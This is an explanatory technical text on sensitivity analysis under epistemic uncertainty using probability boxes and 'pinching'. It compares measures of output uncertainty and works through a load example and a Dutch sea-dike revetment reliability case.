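To see why, suppose that A is uniform between 4 and 6 and B has a mean of 8, and consider the chance that A + B is 12 or less. Since A is at least 4, B must be 8 or less, which happens half the time. If the inputs are independent, the chance is only about 0.20, because A is often too large to keep the sum below 12 even when B is below 8. But if the dependence is unknown, A might be smallest when B is just under 8 and larger when B is lower. The sum would then be 12 or less every time B is 8 or less, so the chance would be 0.5, the same as if A were always 4.

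A different pattern of dependence makes the upper end the same as if A were always 6. The original p-box for A also runs from 4 to 6, so learning that A is uniform over that range does not narrow the bound. Independence rules out these pairings, and any precise distribution for A then halves the exact breadth.

A complete study of A could therefore be worthless or extremely useful, depending on how much A turns out to vary. The score of 32.8% alone does not show this. B does not have this problem, because its standard deviation is already known. Every admissible pinch of B only shifts the normal distribution left or right, so the breadth of the sum is the same for all of them.

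Multiplying inputs, like unknown dependence between them, can make the reduction vary widely with the pinch target, even when each target is a single point. In the earlier three-input product, the reduction was 50% when x was pinched to its midpoint and 0% when it was pinched to 2. At x = 0 the reduction is 100%, because the product is then zero whatever the other inputs are.

### Reporting the range with the nominal pinch

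An analyst who wants one number per input can use a nominal pinch, which fixes the input at its best or central estimate. This is a reasonable default because that estimate is what the analyst currently expects to learn from research. But research is worth doing partly because the result might be different, so the analyst should report the nominal result alongside the range of reductions across the input's possible values.

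For f = ab + a²c, the ranges are easy to compute. Fixing a at a value t leaves a width of t², and fixing c at a value s leaves a width of 22 + 253s. Both widths grow with the target, so the extreme reductions occur at the ends of each input's range:

| Input | Nominal pinch | Range of reductions |
|---|---|---|
| a | 77% | 49% to 94% |
| c | 29% | 6% to 51% |

A ranking is firm only where the ranges do not overlap. Here the nominal scores are far apart, but the ranges overlap slightly, between 49% and 51%. Measuring c could be more useful than measuring a, but only if a is above 16.58, close to its maximum of 17, and c is below 1.06, close to its minimum of 1. Most analysts would therefore still study a first. In Ferson and Tucker's dike example, the ranges for the three most important inputs do not overlap one another, but those for the three least important do.

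If the ranges for two inputs overlap widely, the inputs are tied on this evidence. A difference of a few points between their nominal scores is then a poor reason to fund one study over another, and the choice can be based on cost or feasibility instead.

Ochnio and de Angelis (2025), in *Subinterval Sensitivity for High Dimensional Models*, average over an input's whole range instead of choosing a single target. They cut the range into equal slices, compute the output interval for each slice while the other inputs keep their full ranges, and score the input by how far the average output width falls below the baseline. As the slices get thinner, the score approaches the average reduction over all point pinches. For f, this average would be 75% for a and 29% for c, close to the nominal results.

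This average prevents an unusual midpoint from deciding the ranking, but it hides how much the reduction can vary. In the three-input product, it would be 50%, even though the reduction could be anything from 0% to 100%. The average also gives equal weight to equal lengths of the range, as a uniform distribution does, so it changes if the analyst restates a decay rate as a half-life. The smallest and largest reductions stay the same because changing the scale does not change which values are possible.

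### Why a simulated range may be too narrow

For f, checking the two ends of each input gives the exact range. More often, analysts have to search for the extremes by trying many targets. Ferson and Tucker did this in their first study by drawing random minimums and maximums for A. They had only two numbers to vary, so the search could cover the possibilities well.

The task is much harder if the analyst knows only a minimum, a maximum and a mean. Infinitely many distributions fit those facts, and no short list of parameters describes them all. A simulation can try thousands and still miss the one that gives the largest or smallest reduction. Ferson and Tucker call the results "inner bounds" because the true range contains the simulated one and may be much wider.

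Patterns of dependence are just as numerous, and Ferson and Hajagos (2006) warn in *Varying correlation coefficients can underestimate uncertainty in probabilistic models* that even correlations of +1 and −1 do not reveal the full range of results. An example from Ferson and colleagues, which adds two inputs that are each uniform between 2 and 13, shows how large the gap can be. With a Gaussian copula, the sum has a 50% chance of exceeding 15 at every correlation above −1, because it is symmetric around 15.

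Other patterns of dependence can push that chance close to 0% or 100%. For instance, suppose the second input equals 15.1 minus the first whenever the first is above 2.1, and takes its lowest values otherwise. Both inputs are still uniform between 2 and 13, but their sum is 15.1 about 99% of the time. An analyst who varied only the correlation would miss this case.

In their fifth study, Ferson and Tucker varied the correlation within a handful of copula families and found reductions between 30.4% and 32.5%. They caution that this range may be incomplete. For this sum, the exact answer can be found without a search, because the mean of a sum does not depend on how its parts move together. Every fully specified dependence therefore gives an exact breadth of 2. The exact baseline is 3, so the reduction is always 33%, and the small spread they found is slicing error. A product would still need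 a search, because its mean does depend on how its factors move together.

Sampling can also distort the width of each pinched result. Ochnio and de Angelis tested this on a small neural network with 16 uncertain parameters. When they estimated the output interval for each slice from random samples, some parameters with no effect appeared to matter, because the sampled intervals were too narrow and the missing width counted as a reduction. They advise against this version of their method for models with more than five inputs.

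Ranges that are too narrow can make a ranking look firm when it is not. If the true ranges are 20% to 50% for one input and 40% to 70% for another, a search that misses the outer parts might report 25% to 38% and 45% to 65%. The ranges no longer overlap, so the second input seems certain to be the better one to study. Searching for the extremes with an optimiser helps, but Crespo and colleagues warn that a search can settle on the wrong extreme. A narrow gap between two simulated ranges is therefore not enough to call a ranking firm unless the method guarantees the ends of the ranges.

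## Choosing how to measure the narrowing

A ranking can also seem more reliable than it is if the analyst measures output uncertainty in a way that doesn't suit the decision. The examples so far mostly used width for intervals and breadth for p-boxes. Ferson and Tucker think no single measure is best for all uses, because each one reduces a whole interval, distribution or p-box to one number. This discards information, which is harmless only if that information is irrelevant to the decision.

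In this table, the risk bound runs from p₁ to p₂, the lowest and highest probability of exceeding a limit:

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | area between the upper and lower curves | where along the axis the gap lies |
| Width of the risk bound | p₂ − p₁ | everything away from the limit |
| Upper end alone | p₂ | evidence that the risk cannot be low |
| Log width | log(p₂ / p₁) | the absolute size of the risk |
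| Range | largest output − smallest output | how probable the values are |
| Largest variance | highest variance of any admissible distribution | whether the spread is ignorance or real variation |
| Largest entropy | highest value of −∫ f log₂ f for any admissible density f | the same |
| Nonspecificity | Σ mᵢ log₂(1 + wᵢ), for intervals of width wᵢ and share mᵢ | where the intervals lie |
| Bhattacharyya distance | −log Σ √(aᵢbᵢ), where aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of the smallest and largest outputs in bin i | how far apart the outputs are once they stop overlapping |

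### A load whose ranking reverses

Suppose a beam fails if the load on it exceeds 4. The load is normally distributed, with a mean between 0 and 0.5 and a standard deviation between 1 and 1.5. A study could determine either parameter, and the two are equally uncertain in the sense that each range is 0.5 wide.

| Measure | Baseline | Reduction, mean pinched to 0.25 | Reduction, standard deviation pinched to 1.25 |
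|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.90 | 56% | 44% |
| Width of the bound on exceeding 4 | 0.00003 to 0.0098 | 37% | 81% |
| Width of the bound on exceeding 1 | 0.159 to 0.369 | 61% | 37% |

Breadth puts the mean first. For the probability of failure, the standard deviation comes first by a wide margin.

The chance of exceeding a limit L depends on z = (L − mean) / standard deviation, the number of standard deviations between the mean and the limit. With the standard deviation at 1.25, moving the mean across its whole range changes z from 3.2 to 2.8. With the mean at 0.25, moving the standard deviation across its range changes z from 3.75 to 2.5, about three times as far. In general, a small change in the standard deviation changes z by z times as much as an equal change in the mean. The standard deviation therefore matters more for limits far out in the tail. The mean matters more for limits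 within about one standard deviation of it, which is why it comes first again when the limit is 1.

Breadth gives equal weight to gaps between the curves wherever they occur. In this example, less than 1% of the baseline breadth lies above 4, so the region that matters for failure hardly affects the score.

Breadth is a less trustworthy measure here than its ranges of reductions suggest. Every admissible pinch of the mean reduces the breadth by 56%, and every admissible pinch of the standard deviation reduces it by 44%, so the mean always ranks first by breadth. For the probability of exceeding 4, the reduction is 2% to 61% for the mean and 39% to 98% for the standard deviation. Those ranges overlap, but they favour the standard deviation.

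Hübler (2023), in *Consistent Sensitivity Indices for p-Boxes*, gives a more extreme case, y = x₁²⁰ + x₂. The first input is normal with a mean between −0.5 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Its twentieth power is negligible unless x₁ goes beyond 1, which is rare. Removing the epistemic uncertainty about x₁ reduces the breadth of y by only 2% but lowers the upper limit on the 99.9th percentile by about 15%. An analyst who screened inputs by breadth would probably drop x₁, even though it matters for extreme outputs.

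Breadth also depends on how the analyst expresses the output. Replacing a cost with its logarithm compresses the upper tail and can change the ranking of the inputs. The probability of exceeding a limit stays the same if the analyst converts the limit too.

### Bounds that span orders of magnitude

At baseline, the lower end of the bound on failure is about 0.3% of the upper end. The width therefore nearly equals the upper end, and changes to the lower end barely affect it.

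Consider a different bound, from one in a million to one in a hundred. One study would raise the lower end to one in a thousand, and another would halve the upper end:

| Effect of the study | Reduction in width | Reduction in log width |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end rises from 0.000001 to 0.001 | 10% | 75% |
| Upper end falls from 0.01 to 0.005 | 50% | 7.5% |

Log width is the logarithm of the ratio of the upper end to the lower end. In base 10, it is the number of orders of magnitude between the two ends, which was four at baseline and one after the first study. Doubling the lower end reduces the log width by as much as halving the upper end. The percent reduction is the same in any base.

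The first study doesn't help someone who must show that a risk is below a ceiling, because the highest possible risk is still one in a hundred. It is much more useful than the second for comparing this hazard with others whose risks differ by factors of a thousand. In the load example, both measures rank the mean and standard deviation in the same order. Pinching the mean reduces log width by 26%, and pinching the standard deviation reduces it by 77%.

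Log width doesn't work when the lower end is zero, as in the herd example, where the bound was 0 to 0.477. The baseline ratio is infinite, so the percent reduction is undefined. Replacing zero with a small number makes the ratio finite, but the score then depends on the number chosen. Suppose a pinch narrows a bound from [0, 0.4] to [0.001, 0.4]. The log width falls by 54% if the analyst replaces zero with one in a million, and by 70% with one in a billion.

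Sometimes the lower end is zero only because of how it was calculated. If an analyst cuts the load's p-box into 100 equal slices, every probability is a multiple of 0.01, so a lower end of 0.00003 comes out as zero. Getting a positive lower end would take more than 31,000 equal slices. The analyst should check whether the probability can really be zero before rejecting log width.

Measuring only the upper end avoids this difficulty. It also matches Jin and Sun's rule that a system is certifiably safe if its highest possible failure probability is tolerable. If the tolerable probability for the beam is 0.005, pinching the standard deviation to 1.25 would be enough, because it would bring the upper end down to 0.0026, while pinching the mean to 0.25 would leave it too high at 0.0062. But the upper end doesn't reflect the value of a study that would show the beam to be unsafe, because such a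 study raises the lower end. If the owner would reinforce the beam after such a result, the width of the bound is a better measure.

### Range, variance and entropy

Range works well when the output is an interval, where it equals both the width and the breadth. It is much less useful for a p-box. A normal load has no largest value, so its range is infinite before and after every pinch. Cutting off the tails would make the range finite, but the score would then depend on where the analyst cut them.

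Variance is the usual measure in probabilistic sensitivity analysis. A p-box generally has a range of variances, and even an interval from a to b allows any variance from 0 to (b − a)²/4. To get one number, the analyst can take the largest variance, or the difference between the largest and the smallest.

The main problem with variance is that it includes real variation, which research cannot remove. In the eighth of Ferson and Tucker's earlier studies, removing the variation in A reduced the breadth of the sum by 32% but cut its largest possible variance by about 65%, from 3.42 to 1.2. In their first two studies, the variance of B was about twelve times that of A's central distribution, yet pinching either input reduced the breadth by the same amount. They also argue that variance is often not very useful when the concern is an exceedance risk, as it usually is.

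Hübler tested variance and breadth on the sum of an interval, x₁ in [4, 5], and a precise normal distribution, x₂, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. Breadth correctly attributes all of the epistemic uncertainty to x₁. An index that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2022 uses the largest variance to measure the effect of real variation. All of that variation comes from x₂, so x₂ should score 1, but it scores 0.88. As the interval for x₁ widens from a single point to a width of 2, the score for x₂ drops from 1 to 0.72, although x₂ has not changed.

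Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, in bits. Some researchers measure the uncertainty of a whole p-box by the largest entropy of any distribution it admits. Ferson and Tucker show that this gives a precisely known uniform distribution the same score as an interval with the same ends, although the interval tells the analyst only the distribution's limits. Their input B has an entropy of exactly 2.047 bits despite its uncertain mean, because shifting a normal distribution doesn't change its entropy.

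Percent reductions in entropy also depend on the units. The largest entropy among the normal distributions allowed for the load is 2.63 bits, and pinching the standard deviation to 1.25 reduces it by 10%. If the analyst restates the load in units a hundred times smaller, every entropy rises by 6.64 bits and the same pinch reduces the largest entropy by 3%. Pinching the mean does not reduce it in any units.

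### Nonspecificity and distances between distributions

Nonspecificity measures how many possibilities remain. For a Dempster-Shafer structure, breadth is the average width of the intervals, weighted by their shares. Nonspecificity is the average of log₂(1 + width) with the same weights, so a few very wide intervals affect it less than they affect breadth.

Suppose an output has two intervals with equal shares, one 15 wide and one 1 wide. The breadth is 8 and the nonspecificity is 2.5 bits. Narrowing the wide interval from 15 to 7 reduces the breadth by 50%, while shrinking the narrow one to a point reduces it by only 6%. Either change reduces the nonspecificity by 20%. Because the nonspecificity formula adds 1 to each width, its percentage reductions also depend on the units.

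*Reduction of uncertainty using sensitivity analysis methods for infinite random sets* (Alvarez, 2009) uses nonspecificity to generalise Ferson and Tucker's method. Alvarez wanted to find how best to use resources to narrow the interval between the lower and upper probability of an event. The technique avoids calculating the output p-box and is several orders of magnitude faster, which could make pinching practical for a slow model. However, nonspecificity calculated over the whole output has the same weakness as breadth, because it gives intervals far below the limit as much weight as equally wide intervals near it.

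The Bhattacharyya distance measures how little two distributions overlap. *The Bhattacharyya distance*, by Bi, Broggi and colleagues, combines this measure with random slicing. The method sorts the smallest and the largest outputs into bins and calculates the distance between the two sets, which is zero when they have the same distribution. It needs no fitted curves and can combine several outputs in one score.

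The distance can be misleading because it also depends on variation in the output. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, it is the squared difference between their means divided by eight times the variance. If the mean lies between 0 and 0.5, the distance is 0.02 when the standard deviation is 1.25 and 0.125 when it is 0.5, although the analyst's ignorance is the same and the breadth is 0.5 in both cases. Removing variation from an input can therefore increase the distance and produce a negative reduction. If the smallest and largest outputs share no bins, the distance is infinite, whatever the size of the gap between them.

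Narukawa, Guichard and Takata (2026), in *Uncertainty Importance Evaluation in Probabilistic Risk Assessment Using Wasserstein Distance*, found a related problem with the Borgonovo measure, which compares the densities of two distributions. As they moved one normal distribution away from another, the measure levelled off near its maximum of 1. The Wasserstein distance kept growing almost in proportion to the shift, because it measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Breadth is the simplest Wasserstein distance between the two curves of a p-box. Narukawa and colleagues use the second-order version, which squares the horizontal gaps, averages them and takes the square root, giving large gaps more weight.

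Applied to the two curves of the load's p-box, these measures give four different pictures:

| Measure | Baseline | Reduction, mean pinched to 0.25 | Reduction, standard deviation pinched to 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonspecificity | 0.91 bits | 50% | 36% |
| Second-order Wasserstein distance | 0.95 | 47% | 47% |
| Largest variance between the curves | 2.91 | 23% | 27% |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.088 | 55% | 77% |

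The two measures that rank the standard deviation first don't use the limit of 4, so they would still rank it first if the limit were 1, where the mean matters more.

### Indices that take one distribution at a time

Some methods choose one admissible distribution for each uncertain input, calculate an ordinary sensitivity index, and repeat this for other choices, rather than measuring the whole bound at once. Hall (2006), in *Uncertainty-based sensitivity indices for imprecise probability distributions*, does this with the Sobol' index, which is the share of output variance due to an input, and with the value of learning the input exactly. Each index averages over an input's values under one distribution. Hall reports the lowest and highest results over all admissible distributions, so every input gets an interval instead of a single score. Hall also extends relative entropy, which measures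 how far one distribution departs from another, to imprecise inputs.

Hanson and Hemez (2005), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Model Output*, include an earlier paper by Hall with a worked example, a vibrating mass on a spring. The output is how strongly the system magnifies a vibration. The variance shares are:

- mass: 0 to 0.07
- spring constant: 0.18 to 0.76
- vibration frequency: 0.19 to 0.70

The mass clearly matters least, but the other two are tied. The upper ends of their ranges cannot both be right, because the shares of variance under any one distribution sum to at most 1. The damping coefficient has no index because Hall knew only that it was between 5 and 10 and assumed no distribution, so it had no variance to apportion. The search used 30,000 test points with 50,000 random samples for each.

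These intervals measure something different from pinching. In Hübler's sum of an interval and a normal distribution, x₁ is a constant under each choice, so its share of the variance is always 0 and x₂'s is always 1. Yet learning x₁ would remove all the epistemic uncertainty. In 2019, Schöbi and Sudret proposed an index that measures epistemic influence by the difference between the highest and lowest share, so it gives x₁ a score of zero.

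Bi and colleagues pinch an input to each of a grid of admissible distributions, 100 in their first example, and compare the mean Bhattacharyya distance with the baseline. A second index divides the standard deviation of those distances by their mean, to show how much the result depends on the distribution chosen. They multiply the two indices to get a "comprehensive" one. This product can be zero even for an important input. For example, every admissible pinch of Ferson and Tucker's B gives the same distance, so the second index and the product are both zero, however much the pinch narrows the output. Reporting the two indices separately is safer.

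Repeating a simulation for every choice of distribution takes a lot of computation. *Hybrid Uncertainty Sensitivity Analysis Based on the HSIC for High-Dimensional Responses* criticises most extensions of this kind, including those based on entropy and the Bhattacharyya distance, for relying on such nested simulations.

### Matching the measure to the decision

The analyst should choose the measure from the decision that the calculation will inform:

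- To show that a risk is below a ceiling, use the upper end of the bound at the relevant limit.
- To find out whether a system is safe or unsafe when either answer would lead to action, use the width of the bound.
- To establish the order of magnitude of a risk, use log width, provided the lower end is above zero.
- To describe an output that several users will compare with different limits, use breadth.
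- To reduce real variation through engineering, use variance.

Analysts should choose the measure before the first pinch. In the load example, an analyst who prefers to study the mean could report breadth, and one who prefers to study the standard deviation could report the risk of exceeding 4, both with correct arithmetic. Writing down the measure, the limit and the units in advance prevents analysts from picking a measure because it favors the input they prefer.

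A second measure is worth reporting because it takes almost no extra work once the pinched results exist, and it should cover something the first leaves out. When a bound spans several orders of magnitude, its width and upper end are nearly the same number, so the upper end is better paired with log width. Breadth pairs well with the width of the bound at the limit that matters most.

If the two measures rank the inputs differently, averaging them would hide the disagreement. For the beam, an engineer trying to prevent failure should study the standard deviation first. Someone estimating the average load, perhaps to budget for wear, should study the mean, because the average load doesn't depend on the standard deviation.

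## A complete case, the reliability of a dike

Ferson and Tucker apply pinching to a sea dike, working from its inputs to a recommendation about what to study. A revetment, a facing of heavy blocks, protects the dike from the surf. In *A semi-probabilistic assessment rule for the stability of block revetments*, Jongejan and Klein Breteler (2015) describe how pressure from a breaking wave spreads through the layer beneath the blocks and can push one out. The sea may then erode the dike behind the blocks, so a failed revetment makes a flood possible but not certain.

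The example comes from Hall and Lawry's analysis of a dike on the Frisian coast of the Netherlands, in *Imprecise Probabilities of Engineering System Failure* (2001). Ferson and Tucker changed some of the inputs, so their results do not describe the real dike.

### The formula and its inputs

The model subtracts the stress on the revetment from its strength:

Z = ΔD − H tan α / (M cos α √s)

Z is the safety margin in metres. The revetment holds if Z is positive and fails if Z is negative. The strength, ΔD, depends only on the blocks, and the rest of the formula is the stress from the waves.

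| Input | Range or distribution |
|---|---|
| Δ, relative density of the blocks | 1.60 to 1.65 |
| D, thickness of the blocks | 0.68 to 0.72 m |
| α, slope of the revetment | tangent from 0.32 to 0.34 |
| M, model factor | 3.0 to 5.2 |
| H, significant wave height (the average of the highest third of waves) | Weibull, scale 1.2 to 1.5 m, shape 10 to 12 |
| s, offshore wave steepness | normal, mean 0.039 to 0.041, standard deviation 0.005 to 0.006 |

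Density, thickness and slope each have one true value at a given stretch of dike, so intervals suit them. Wave height and steepness vary with the weather, and the analyst knows the family of each one's distribution but not its exact parameters. The scale of the Weibull distribution sets the typical wave height, and the shape sets how tightly the heights cluster around it.

M represents doubt about the formula itself, not a physical part of the dike. Hall and Lawry took M's limits from experiments, and only ten relevant measurements existed for the site.

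### Four estimates of the failure probability

Ferson and Tucker calculated the probability that Z is negative in four ways:

| Method | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Monte Carlo | 0.0000141 |
| Second-order Monte Carlo | mean 0.000149, maximum 0.008 |
| Probability bounds, independent inputs | 0 to 0.044 |
| Probability bounds, unknown dependence | at most about 0.24 |

The ordinary simulation used a uniform distribution in place of each interval and set the parameters of the two wave distributions to their midpoints. Ten million runs produced only about 140 failures.

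Second-order Monte Carlo uses two loops to separate ignorance from real variation. The outer loop draws a value for each of the eight poorly known quantities (Δ, D, α, M and the two parameters of each wave distribution). The inner loop calculates the failure probability for those values. Ferson and Tucker ran the outer loop 10,000 times, and the highest failure probability they found was 0.008.

The bounds come from cutting the p-boxes for H and s into 100 slices each, as in the slicing algorithm, which gives 10,000 cells with a probability of 0.0001 each. In one of the worst cells, the waves are between 1.36 and 1.77 m high and the steepness is between 0.0235 and 0.0294. Z can be anywhere from −0.294 to 0.675 m there, so the revetment might fail or hold. The upper bound of 0.044 on the probability of failure means that failure is possible in about 440 cells. The lower bound is zero because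 no cell makes failure certain.

The upper end is about 3,100 times the ordinary Monte Carlo figure. The formula is simple enough to check whether the method overstates the risk. With all eight quantities set to their least favourable values, only the waves vary, and the failure probability is 0.043. The small difference from 0.044 comes from slicing.

The second-order simulation missed this case because the case requires eight unfavourable values at once. If the eight draws are independent and uniform, the chance that all of them fall in the worst tenth of their ranges is one in 100 million. The case looks negligible only because the analyst assumed uniform distributions, which the ranges alone do not justify.

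The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent. Wave height and steepness both depend on the weather, so they could easily be related. Dropping the assumption raises the upper end from 0.044 to about 0.24.

### Which input to study

Ferson and Tucker pinched the four intervals to their midpoints and the two wave inputs to the precise distributions from the ordinary simulation. They then searched for the smallest and largest reductions over all admissible pinches, keeping the wave inputs in their Weibull and normal families:

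| Pinched input | Nominal percent reduction | Range of reductions |
|---|---|---|
| M, model factor | 53% | 41% to 60% |
| H, wave height | 23% | 15% to 30% |
| D, block thickness | 10% | 9.2% to 11% |
| α, slope | 6.5% | 3.8% to 9.1% |
| Δ, block density | 5.5% | 4.7% to 5.7% |
| s, wave steepness | 3.6% | 2.0% to 5.2% |

These results support studying M first. The ranking of M first and H second is firm, because the lowest result for M (41%) is well above the highest for H (30%), and the lowest for H is well above the highest for D.

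D ranks third, which can be confirmed by calculating the breadth of Z from the means of its two bounding curves, as for the sum of A and B earlier. Pinching D always reduces the breadth by between 10% and 11%, while pinching the slope never reduces it by much more than 9%. The calculation is needed because only a tenth of a percentage point separates the worst simulated result for D from the best for the slope, which is too little to trust in a simulated range. The ranges for slope, density and steepness overlap, so the order of the last three is uncertain.

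M comes first because its range is so wide. The stress is inversely proportional to M, so it is 73% higher at M = 3.0 than at M = 5.2. Varying the scale of the wave heights across its range changes the stress by 25%, and doing the same with the slope changes it by 7%.

### Why the derivatives disagree

Ferson and Tucker also calculated the derivative of Z with respect to each input. Because the inputs are uncertain, the mean of each derivative is a range. By this measure wave steepness matters most and M matters least:

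| Input | Mean derivative of Z | Change in Z if the input rises by 1% | Largest error in the central value |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 4.5 to 11.9 | +0.3 cm | 2.5% |
| α | −3.2 to −1.4 | −0.6 cm | 3% |
| D | 1.60 to 1.65 | +1.1 cm | 3% |
| Δ | 0.68 to 0.72 | +1.1 cm | 1.5% |
| H | −0.62 to −0.32 | −0.5 cm | 11% |
| M | 0.07 to 0.30 | +0.5 cm | 27% |

The last two columns were calculated from the formula using central input values. The error for H is in the scale of its distribution, and the error for s is in the mean of its distribution.

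Steepness ranks first because of its units. A derivative gives the effect of a one-unit change, but s is only about 0.04, so such a change would multiply it by 26. Ferson and Tucker suggest expressing derivatives in proportional terms to avoid this problem. A 1% change in steepness moves the margin less than a 1% change in any other input does.

Ranking the inputs by proportional changes alone would still put M near the bottom, because it ignores how much the analyst knows about each one. Multiplying the last two columns accounts for this. The possible error in M changes the margin by about 15 cm, the error in H by about 6 cm, the error in D by about 3 cm, and the other three by 2 cm or less. This rough calculation gives the same order as pinching.

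### Studying an input and controlling it

The derivatives are still useful to an engineer who wants a stronger dike. Ferson and Tucker suggest that the slope and the block thickness may be the best inputs to alter. Each extra centimetre of thickness adds at least 1.6 cm to the margin. Making the blocks 10 cm thicker would cut the highest possible failure probability from 0.043 to about 0.003, even without new information about the other inputs.

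Measuring the existing blocks more carefully would achieve much less, because the analyst already knows their thickness to within 2 cm. Thickness is therefore more useful to control than to study. M represents the error in a formula, which an engineer cannot adjust but can estimate through experiments.

A variance-based analysis could lead to spending the research budget on different inputs. Jongejan and Klein Breteler calculated how much each input contributed to the variance of a simplified safety margin for Dutch block revetments. Waves and water levels dominated, and the model factor contributed only about 2% to 8%. They used a more detailed model and gave the model factor a precise distribution, so their percentages are not directly comparable with Ferson and Tucker's. But the variance also includes differences between calm and stormy years. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and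 environmental decision support* recommends averaging over such variation before ranking inputs for research.

### Which study would lower the failure probability

The percent reductions in the pinching table measure the breadth of Z, but the dike fails only in the lower tail, so the table does not by itself say which study would lower the 0.044. Ferson and Tucker do not report the failure probability after each pinch, but it follows from their formula. For each nominal pinch, the other inputs stay at their least favourable values:

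| Pinched input | Highest failure probability | Reduction in that probability | Reduction in breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.043 | | |
| M | 0.00006 | more than 99% | 53% |
| H | 0.005 | 89% | 23% |
| α | 0.024 | 44% | 6.5% |
| D | 0.026 | 40% | 10% |
| s | 0.026 | 39% | 3.6% |
| Δ | 0.033 | 24% | 5.5% |

M and H remain the top two inputs under the new measure, so the recommendation stays the same. Steepness gains the most importance, because pinching it reduces the breadth least of all but affects the failure probability about as much as block thickness does. In the worst case, most failures happen when the steepness is unusually low, because low steepness raises the stress.

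However, the first two places in the ranking are no longer certain. Any input might turn out to have its least favourable value, which would leave the highest failure probability at 0.043, so every range of reductions starts at zero. If experiments showed that M is 3.5, the highest failure probability would fall to 0.002, but a value of 3.0 would leave it unchanged. A study of wave height could lower it to 0.0003 if the waves proved as mild as the p-box allows.

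With the inputs in Hall and Lawry's original analysis, the failure probability was between 1 in 10 million and 2 in 1,000, and the limits on M again accounted for most of that width. Hall and Lawry then replaced the interval for M with a fuzzy set that gave more weight to its central values. This lowered the upper end to 6 in 10,000, a reduction of 70%. The new range also excluded the 9 in 10,000 that a conventional analysis had given, because the two methods treated low values of M differently. Low values of M make failure likely, so an analyst needs good evidence before ruling them out.

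The formula assumes a straight-line relationship between two combinations of the inputs, and M is the slope of that line. Pinching M to one number removes the doubt about the slope but still assumes the line is straight, so even a perfect measurement of M might leave the failure probability uncertain. Hall and Lawry found little support for a straight line in the ten measurements. When they dropped M and assumed only that larger waves make failure more likely and heavier or thicker blocks make it less likely, with a similar rule for slope and steepness, the bound widened to between 0.00002 and 0.87. Experiments on the revetment should therefore cover enough different wave conditions to test the shape of the relationship as well as its slope.

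## Reading the ranking when inputs interact

In the last dike table, the six reductions in breadth sum to about 102%, while the six reductions in the highest failure probability sum to more than 330%. Both columns use the same formula, inputs and pinches. The totals differ because the inputs combine almost like a sum in their effect on breadth but interact strongly in their effect on the highest failure probability. A ranking of single pinches can mislead when inputs interact.

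### When the reductions sum to 100%

Breadth is a difference between two means, so when the output is a sum of independent inputs, their breadths add up to the output's breadth. Pinching one input to a precise distribution removes exactly that input's breadth, and the percentage reductions for all the inputs sum to 100%.

In Ferson and Tucker's sum A + B, the exact reduction from pinching each input is 50%, so the two reductions add up to 100%. Ferson and Tucker, however, report 47.1% and 47.2%, and conclude from the shortfall that such reductions are not shares of a total "even for additive models under independence". The shortfall appears to come from rounding in the slicing. Each pinch removed 1.00, which is half of the exact baseline of 2 but only 47% of the computed 2.12.

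Log width does the same for products of positive intervals. The ratio of the upper end to the lower end of the product is the product of the inputs' own ratios, so the logarithms add. Suppose x lies in [1, 2], y in [1, 4] and z in [1, 8]. Their product lies in [1, 64], and pinching each input to its midpoint gives:

| Pinched input | Reduction in width | Reduction in log width |
|---|---|---|
| x | 26.2% | 16.7% |
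| y | 40.5% | 33.3% |
| z | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Total | 116.7% | 100% |

The reductions in log width would be the same for any other single value in each range, while the reductions in width would not.

Even for a sum, the reductions may not total 100% if the dependence between A and B is unknown. The exact nominal reductions are then a third each for A, B and the dependence. These total 100% only because of the target distribution chosen for A. With other admissible targets for A, the total could be anywhere from 67% to 133%.

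### Overlap and masking

Ferson and Tucker's general point, that the reductions from pinching inputs one at a time can't simply be added, holds for many other formulas. The single reductions for their product of three inputs sum to 150%, but they overlap. Pinching two of the inputs together gives a reduction of 75% rather than 100%, because the second pinch can only halve the uncertainty left by the first.

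Overlap also explains the large total for the dike's failure probability. The highest probability arises only when every input is unfavourable at once, so correcting any one of them removes much of the risk.

Masking is the opposite problem, in which an input seems unimportant because another one hides its effect. Suppose two crews repair a line, each needing between 0 and 1 day, and the line reopens when the slower crew finishes. The output is the larger of the two times, so the baseline is [0, 1]. Pinching either time to 0.1 leaves [0.1, 1], which reduces the width by only 10%. Pinching both to 0.1 makes the output 0.1, which reduces the width by 100%. An analyst who looked only at the reductions from pinching one input at a time might drop both inputs.

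Adding crews makes the masking worse. With five of them, pinching any four times to 0.1 still leaves [0.1, 1].

Pinching to the midpoint does not reveal this interaction. Pinching either of two crews' times to 0.5 reduces the width by 50%, so the reductions sum to 100%, as they would if the output were the sum of the two times. Pinching either time to 0.9 reduces the width by 90%, so the reductions sum to 180%. The range of reductions is more informative because it runs from 0% to 100% for both inputs.

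If pinching every input at once would remove all of the measured uncertainty, individual reductions that sum to less than 100% mean that some inputs mask each other, and a sum above 100% means that some overlap. A sum near 100% is harder to interpret because masking among some inputs can cancel overlap among others.

### Pinching several inputs together

The direct test for interaction is to pinch two or more inputs in the same run and compare the result with the sum of their single reductions. Feng (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Systems under Epistemic Uncertainty with Probability Bounds Analysis*, did this for a circuit with five components. Components 1 and 2 are one type, 3 and 4 are another, and 5 is a bridge between the two paths through the circuit. Each component has a random lifetime with a poorly known failure rate. Feng pinched the rates to precise values and measured the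 area between the highest and lowest survival curves:

| Pinched components | Sum of single reductions | Joint reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| 3 and 4 | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 50.1% | 53.2% |

Some joint reductions are larger than the sums of the single reductions and some are smaller, but all are close, so the single reductions are a fair guide here. They also correctly predict that studying components 3 and 4 would be more useful than studying the group of three.

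Joint pinching matters more for the dike. Block thickness, slope, density and wave steepness ranked lowest, and pinching any one of them reduces the breadth by 10% or less. Pinching all four together reduces it by 26%, slightly more than the 23% for wave height, which ranked second. It also lowers the highest failure probability from 0.043 to just under 0.005, about as far as pinching wave height does. One survey of the blocks might determine three of the four, so the analyst should score them as a group before dismissing them.

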